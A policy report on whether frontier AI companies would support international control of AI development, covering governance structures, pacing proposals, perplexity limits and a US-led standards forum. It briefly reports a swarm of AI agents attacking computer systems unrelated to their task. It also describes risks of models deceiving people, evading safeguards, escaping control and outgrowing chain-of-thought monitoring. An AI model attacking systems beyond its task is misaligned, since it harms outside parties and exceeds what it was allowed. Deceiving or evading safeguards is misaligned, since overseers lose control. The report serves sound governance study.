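# Where frontier AI companies stand on internationalizing AI development

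## What internationalizing AI would ask of a company

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides what to build, within the laws of the countries where it works, and keeps what it builds. Internationalizing AI development means moving some of that control to a body shared by several states. Proposals differ widely in how much control they would move. Under some, governments would agree on common safety tests. Under others, the companies would have to end their own frontier research, and a single multinational laboratory would replace it. A chief executive can sincerely want the tests and dread the laboratory, so we learn little from a speech in favor of "international governance" unless we know how much control the speaker would give up.

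Training a frontier model usually takes months, during which a very large number of specialized chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run, copy or alter the model. To see who would control a model under a proposal, it helps to ask who would decide on the training run and who would end up with the weights. It also helps to ask who would employ the researchers and who would take the profit.

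### Who owns the companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (The Irish Times, 2026). Its largest outside owners have almost no say in running it. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all in shares that carry no vote on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. Public shareholders split the remaining votes, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class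 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. The company says in *Built to benefit everyone* that this nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business. The foundation owns a minority of the shares but has control because it appoints the directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held 26% and Microsoft 27% (*OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*). Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial stake in the company, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

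Both companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives a board some legal room to accept an international arrangement that costs shareholders money, but does not oblige it to do so.

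Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the brokerage Webull. Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which also develops AI. China's developers include Alibaba, a listed company, and private firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris.

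At the large American companies, a government that proposed to share control of AI would be bargaining with a small group of founders, trustees and foundation directors. Outside investors own much of the companies' value, but they would mostly have to influence the decision by means other than a shareholder vote.

### Four degrees of shared control

The mildest degree is **shared standards**. Governments agree on which models to scrutinize, which tests to run and what developers should report, and each government applies the standards at home. The network of AI safety institutes that several governments formed in 2024 is an early version. A US-led forum, meaning a group of governments that Washington convenes and whose members get access to frontier models, would also belong in this category if its standards were not binding.

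**Inspection with binding limits** goes further. It is usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use into weapons. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and their governments require private firms to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. The firms still design, own and run reactors for profit, and the agency must protect their commercial secrets.

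An IAEA-type agency that limited AI training in both the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers, would have more authority over the great powers than the IAEA has ever had. The IAEA does not cap how many reactors a country builds. The United States and China are also among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, which accept inspection only at civilian sites that they volunteer.

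On the other hand, AI may be easier to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier training needs huge, visible data centers, and that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that states control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield says this argument depends on progress continuing to come from more computing power. If much smaller clusters could train a frontier model, inspectors would have far more sites to check.

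In a **joint venture**, states own the enterprise and companies work for it under contract. The precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, recounts its history in detail (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements in 1964. Votes were weighted by expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. Members invested capital and earned a return on it, and they had free access to the inventions and technical data. Private manufacturers competed for the contracts, and an American company, Comsat, served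 as manager in the early years. The first satellite went up in 1965, and coverage reached every continent in 1969. Permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40% from 1973, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

A **single laboratory** would do the frontier research itself. The model is CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Member states fund it in proportion to national income and govern it through a council in which each has one vote. CERN employs the people who build and run its accelerators, but universities employ most of the physicists who use them. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Companies supply CERN with magnets, electronics and construction, but it never took over their business, because high-energy particle physics was not a commercial industry. Its history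 therefore offers no guidance on how a CERN-type AI project that replaced company research could displace some of the most valuable firms in the world.

Neither CERN nor early Intelsat is much of a precedent for rival powers building a strategic technology together. Among these precedents, only the IAEA had both the United States and the Soviet Union as founding members. CERN started without either of them, and the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by creating its own satellite organization.

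The degrees can also overlap. Belfield treats domestic regulation, an inspectorate, an agreement on chips and an allied development project as separate institutions that could support one another. A joint venture would probably need inspectors, because its members would want to know that nobody was training a rival model outside it.

### One training run under each degree

Suppose an American company called Calder has raised $10 billion to train its next model and has the chips ready. The table shows what each degree of internationalization would likely mean for Calder, though real proposals vary.

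| | Decides on the run | Holds the weights | Employs the researchers | Receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Calder | Calder | Calder | Calder's shareholders |
| Inspection with binding limits | Calder, if the run falls within the limits and the regulator approves | Calder, under security rules | Calder | Calder's shareholders |
| Joint venture | A board of member states | The venture or its member states | Calder, if it wins the contract | The venture's shareholders, chiefly states; Calder earns a fee |
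| Single laboratory | A council of member states | The laboratory | The laboratory | No private owner; member states decide how to share any income |

Shared standards would cost Calder some paperwork and perhaps a delay before release. Its directors would still pick the day on which training starts.

Inspection would change that. In Belfield's version of national regulation, Calder would notify the government before the run and might have to submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does. Auditors would compare the use of its data centers with what it had declared, and a company that refused could lose its access to advanced chips. The international agency would check that the US system worked, rather than inspect Calder itself, and states without a certified system could not import the chips. If Calder's run went over an agreed ceiling,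 Calder would have to wait, but so would its competitors, provided the inspectors were good enough. The quality of inspection matters a lot to Calder because it would lose time and revenue in any delay, but could also lose its place in the market if its competitors evaded the ceiling.

In a joint venture, the company would no longer make the decision. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out one detailed design, which would give the United States 52% of the votes, divide the encrypted weights among the founding states and let companies buy non-voting shares. The members would ban frontier training outside the project. If Calder won the contract, it could work on a training run several times larger than it could have paid for alone, but if it lost, it might have no lawful way to train a frontier model. I expect this would divide the industry,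 since a company that thinks it will win the contract has much less to fear than one that thinks it won't.

Under the single laboratory, Calder's training run does not go ahead. Its researchers can apply for jobs at the laboratory. If the member states allow it, Calder can also rent out its data centers or sell products that use the laboratory's models. It keeps its customers and existing models but has no claim to the next model.

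A company therefore gives up much more at some of the four steps than at others. It loses some freedom of action in moving from shared standards to inspection, but moving from inspection to the joint venture means losing the weights and most of the profit, which are what its investors paid for.

### Blocking, assenting and sponsoring

Calder's ability to stop any of this depends partly on the law. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines veto players as the individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. Policy gets harder to change as their number grows and their positions move apart. The obvious examples are presidents, legislative chambers and the parties in a coalition government, not companies. If the United States joined by formal treaty, the president and two-thirds of the senators voting would have to agree, but Calder's directors would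 have no vote. The directors could legally refuse only what the law leaves voluntary, such as bidding for a contract.

A company could still have a practical veto. Tsebelis allowed that powerful interest groups can act as veto players in the policy areas that concern them, and that someone in a sensitive position can be one de facto, such as a chairman of the Senate's armed services committee who blocked policies of two presidents. He left such actors out of his comparison of whole political systems because they vary so much from case to case, but he added that a study of a single case has to identify them, and internationalizing AI is a single case. Calder might have a practical veto because a third of the senators listen to it, or because a joint venture would fail without its engineers and they refuse to take part. Whether either is true is a factual question, and the answer could differ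 between companies. It could also depend on the degree of internationalization, since an inspectorate needs Calder's compliance, which a government can compel, whereas a joint venture needs its skill and goodwill, which are much harder to compel.

I call a company a sponsor of a policy if it spends money, uses its influence or gives up commercial advantage to bring the policy about. If Calder signs an open letter but sends nobody to the Senate hearing, it has only given passive assent. It would be a sponsor if it paid lobbyists to find the missing votes, opened its data centers to trial inspections before any law required them, or offered the joint venture its weights. A sponsor can be self-interested, and a company that expects to win the contract may be the most energetic one of all. A company that sponsors one degree of internationalization won't necessarily sponsor the next. Calder might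 campaign for shared standards because it hopes they will make a joint venture look unnecessary.

The rest of this report is about whether the frontier companies would block or sponsor an agreement under which rival states share control of frontier AI or build it together. Companies may well differ in which they would do and how far they would go.

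## Support for international inspection and limits while companies keep building

Under inspection with binding limits, Calder would lose some freedom but keep its weights, researchers and profits. OpenAI's leaders have asked for this kind of regime since 2023, and Anthropic's leaders joined them in 2026. By then, both companies also wanted a way to slow all the leading developers at once, which people in the industry call pacing.

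### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed international inspection and limits in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), six months after the company released ChatGPT. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought that within ten years AI might outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

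The founders wanted "something like an IAEA" with authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, demand audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a model and set the level of security around it. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of it, and individual countries could then implement it. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

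The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and they mentioned two ways to do so. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The yearly cap is an early version of pacing. The founders gave no number for the cap or the threshold.

Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no license and face no audit. The founders argued that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same rules to them would distract from the real danger. This is a reasonable design for an agency with few inspectors, and it spares small firms a cost they could not afford. It also meant that the strict rules would have covered nothing OpenAI then sold, including its best model, GPT-4,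 which was two months old. A company gives up little by asking for heavy regulation of a product nobody has built, so the companies' requests in 2026, when they thought they were close to such systems, are better evidence of what they would accept.

OpenAI's founders did not want to stop developing superintelligence. They thought preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build and more groups were working on it.

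### From an inspectorate to a brake

OpenAI repeated parts of the 2023 proposal in later documents. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Our principles*, it wrote that it expected periods of working with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman made the IAEA comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026.

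On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement that called for a mechanism to let the leading developers pause together. Soon afterwards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and a public dispute followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* said the report arguably mattered more than the dispute.

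A month later, employees of several frontier companies backed the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers say these tools do not yet exist. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not ask anyone to do so now.

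The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They signed as employees, and according to a notice on the page, the personal comments do not necessarily represent any company's views. OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken up pacing in their own publications or those of their chief executives. For Google and Meta, the signatures show only that some senior people agree.

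Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the request into a plan that September. He had thought slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

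Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei is much more guarded about this last step, which he wants only "to the extent this is possible". Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the plan, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

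A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had gone somewhat further on enforcement in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies already publish their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to develop further. Pachocki wanted to turn these into mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

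Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both wanted the world to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman, who has separately backed a US-led forum, also asked for shared standards. Except for verification, these requests were milder than the inspectorate proposed in 2023. The US government rejected any new global structure to constrain AI, but Britain was more receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that it would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the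 G20 in 2027.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that people keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

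Anthropic's position appeared at about the same time. On December 1, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported OpenAI's call for limits alongside Anthropic's wish to pace frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace the frontier as a whole. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes AI can be safe.

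It is unclear how this fits with Anthropic's request in June. Perhaps the company wants a way to slow or stop development in an emergency but hopes never to use it. Since 2023, the companies have become more specific about limits and less specific about an international authority. The 2023 proposal would have given a world agency power over developers but left the cap vague. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that developers would agree among themselves, while Amodei proposed legislation.

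### Why a company won't slow down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Pachocki says that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever does not. This is the best argument for an international agreement, because it explains how every developer could want to slow down without any of them doing so.

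Suppose Calder has one serious competitor, a Chinese company called Lanting. Each can pace, meaning it stays under an agreed limit, or race. We can give each outcome a made-up score. If one races while the other paces, the one that races gets 4 points because it takes the market, and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, since they keep up with each other but both risk losing control of the models. If both pace, each gets 3, since that risk falls and their relative positions stay the same.

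| (Calder's score, Lanting's score) | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Calder races, Lanting paces | 4, 1 | 1.6, 1.8 |
| Calder paces, Lanting races | 1, 4 | 1.8, 1.6 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Without inspection, Calder does better by racing, whatever Lanting does. Racing earns it 4 points rather than 3 if Lanting paces, and 2 rather than 1 if Lanting races. The same is true for Lanting, so both race and earn 2, when each could have earned 3 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

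Suppose inspectors catch a cheating company 80% of the time, early enough for the other company to start racing again. When caught, the cheat gets the 2 points of an ordinary race but loses 1 as a penalty, so its average score is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The company that kept its word averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. If Lanting paces, Calder now gets 3 by pacing and 1.6 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat.

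If a competitor races, racing still earns more than pacing, 2 points to 1.8, so the agreement can still fail if each side expects the other to break it. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. But Calder no longer needs much trust in Lanting. With these numbers, it should pace if it thinks the chance that Lanting will pace is greater than one in eight.

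With the 1-point penalty, inspectors have to catch more than one cheat in three to make cheating worse than complying. Without it, they have to catch more than half. The value of winning matters more than the penalty. If winning the race alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch almost four cheats in five, even with the penalty. The companies want limits because AI may soon improve itself very quickly, but that could also make cheating harder to deter, because a short secret lead could be worth a great deal and inspectors would have little time to find the cheat.

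The argument also depends on both sides preferring a paced world to a race. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would score the race higher. So might a developer that is behind, because pacing could keep it behind. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Lanting would have reason to question a limit that keeps it in second place. A Chinese company or the Chinese government might value mutual pacing at less than 2 points unless the agreement also offered something else, such as chips or access to models.

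A company can also slow down alone. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling when necessary, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. OpenAI paused some training in September, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Amodei has long argued that a careful company can also lead its competitors to be more careful. New recruits to Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Such pressure makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, and it may be enough to produce a short delay or a better test. Amodei still concluded that the industry needs legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect such pressure to produce a long slowdown.

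The dilemma is harder to solve with more developers. If there are only two companies, inspectors have to watch just one competitor for each, but if there are ten, a single company outside the agreement could take the market from the other nine. Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. An agreement limited to American companies would solve the dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the one between the United States and China.

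### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

An agreement to pace AI development also needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI's founders suggested computing power in 2023. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity instead and published OpenAI's scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen in training. A lower score is better. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average.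 A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. On a test set drawn from its internal source code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

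Limiting perplexity has advantages over limiting computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a fixed ceiling on computing power allows more capable models every year. Perplexity reflects those gains because it is measured on the resulting model. Developers also track it during training, so Calder could stop a run when perplexity reached an agreed value. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing regimes.

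A limit on perplexity may also help with OpenAI's main worry, which is monitoring. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that this is getting less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter without any written reasoning. A perplexity limit would constrain pretraining, and so act on one cause of the decline in reliability.

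A limit based on perplexity would require inspectors to have access to the models. They can estimate a data center's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they can learn a model's perplexity only by running the model or trusting its developer. For an agreement between rival states, the need for access may be the more serious drawback.

The measure also misses much of the improvement that comes after pretraining, when developers use other methods, such as rewarding a model for correct answers, and let it reason at length before it replies. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from this later work, including the shift to reasoning models. If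 governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, GPT-5.2 might well have complied with it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports a related objection from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He said that perplexity does not correlate well with a model's full range of abilities, that developers can game it, and that a limit on it could push them to focus on post-training.

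Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total log-score of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their models score 0.90 and 0.75 per token. On OpenAI's scale, the first looks like GPT-4 and the second like a model that does groundbreaking mathematics. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on which text to use, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than medical notes.

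Companies normally cheat on tests to look better, but a limit would also give Calder a reason to look worse. It could leave the kind of material inspectors use out of its training data, then add the missing skill afterwards. A reliable test would require inspectors to run the model themselves on text from many fields that no developer had seen. OpenAI's test set of its own code wouldn't work, because OpenAI can see it and other companies can't. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits to having little unseen text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how it was measured.

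A company's perplexity scores over time, on the same text and with the same tokens, would still show whether its pretraining was speeding up. Mowshowitz thinks this matters most at first. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once, which would be harder to evade but would give the parties more to argue about. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic didn't name a concrete alternative. Anthropic later released some information about its perplexity scores.

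### Where the limit sits, who checks and what a breach costs

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be. Constantin notes that they also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI's published scores narrow the range a little. It has already trained models below 0.8, so a limit there would forbid work it has already done. A limit below 0.68 would come too late to prepare for the abilities it expects between 0.68 and 0.70. But nobody can say which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping frontier AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A regulator could set a cautious number and adjust it later, which is roughly what OpenAI means when it says that "there should be evolving limits". In *People must remain in control of the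 future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be right if the developers decided when the limits moved, but an evolving limit could be as binding as a fixed one if an outside body decided.

If the agreed number were 0.72 and Calder's run reached it in the ninth week, someone would have to confirm the score, read Calder's evidence about its safeguards, and decide whether training could go on. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is the most developed answer to who would do this. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Bank supervisors have the power of the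 state behind them, whereas evaluators who work at a company's invitation could report that Calder had passed 0.72 but could not make it stop training.

The United States has not yet supplied that power. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Altman has offered perplexity as a way to advance the accord's goals, so OpenAI is trying to build its limits on a nonbinding American agreement. Karpf objects to the whole approach because it lets the industry police itself. Amodei would presumably reply that he has asked for legislation. He also says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.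 Even if all the companies wanted such an agreement, they could not complete it on their own.

It is less clear who would inspect a Chinese company. China is unlikely to give American evaluators employee-level access at Lanting's offices, and the United States would hesitate to let Chinese evaluators into Calder's. An inspector who can run a model to test its perplexity is also close to being able to steal it. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority that could in principle do the inspections, but it did not explain why either government would let the authority in.

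The companies have said least about penalties. In 2023 OpenAI's founders listed what an agency could inspect and restrict but named no punishment for a developer that refused. The most practical sanction is probably the one in Belfield's scheme, cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips. It could work well against Calder, which cannot train its next model without them. It would have less force against Lanting, because the United States already restricts the sale of such chips to China and Amodei wants those restrictions to stay. Washington would have to offer Lanting some chips before it could threaten to cut them off.

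## Support for a US-led forum

The heads of the leading American companies have mostly proposed that coordination begin with the United States and its allies, who could agree more quickly. They hope that other countries will then find reasons to join, and they would leave for later the question of how inspectors would get into Lanting's offices, which nobody has explained. Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" in a July 2024 interview with Axios (2024). In the summer of 2026 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each published a version of this proposal.

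### The G7 lunch and Altman's forum

On June 17, 2026, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the G7 leaders at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to Semafor, Altman spoke first and suggested an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models. Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Amodei wanted the coalition's members to cooperate on access to frontier models and to trade chips with each other but not with China.

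Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. He compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. The board is a slightly awkward model for a coalition of democracies because China is a member.

The lunch produced no binding commitments. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters he hoped common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. Access mattered to the guests because Washington had cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models five days earlier. The companies wanted a single set of rules because conflicting national ones would break up their market. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called their proposal obviously self-serving but recommended accepting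 it if governments and civil society took part and the result was enforceable.

Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance Instead of Ceding Responsibilities* (2026). Two weeks later, he wrote in the Financial Times that the forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. He wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

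Unlike the existing network of safety institutes, this forum would offer member countries access to AI models, and a country that broke the rules could presumably lose that access. But the models belong to OpenAI and its competitors, so the forum could cut off a country only if the companies agreed to turn away customers or the US government ordered them to. SiliconANGLE adds that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center, which would make violations hard to find.

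### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published the most detailed plan on July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It is much more modest than the CERN-like laboratory he has also wished for. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

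AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's money. Hassabis says it needs substantial funding to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale testing. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said most board members should be independent of the industry. Government, companies and open-source developers would also have seats.

If Calder's new model scored above the body's thresholds on a set of benchmarks, the model would count as "Frontier-class" and Calder as a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Calder would voluntarily share its Frontier-class model for up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards.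 The body would consult the companies about the tests at first, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including those from other countries, would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so the voluntary stage could last a long time. If the danger became serious, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Federal supervision might ease the competition-law problem that Amodei has raised, although Hassabis doesn't discuss it.

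The tests are required only before release, so Calder could still train any model it liked and use it internally, including to build the next one. The 30-day review would therefore do little about recursive self-improvement. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) recommends that companies also commit to giving evaluators access to unreleased internal systems for several years.

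Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk publicly praised the plan, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that by July 20 the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-like watchdog. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the federal version stalled.

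On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how it would enforce anything.

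The Standards Authority would resemble FINRA, but without a government regulator like the SEC behind it. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it, and a firm it expels loses most of its business. Calder could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. Even so, the three companies have done more than praise the idea, since setting up such a body takes money and staff.

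### Amodei's agency and his coalition of democracies

Amodei would give the government more power than Hassabis would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or government-authorized private testers could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei limited this power to those four risks and also wanted protections against political favoritism.

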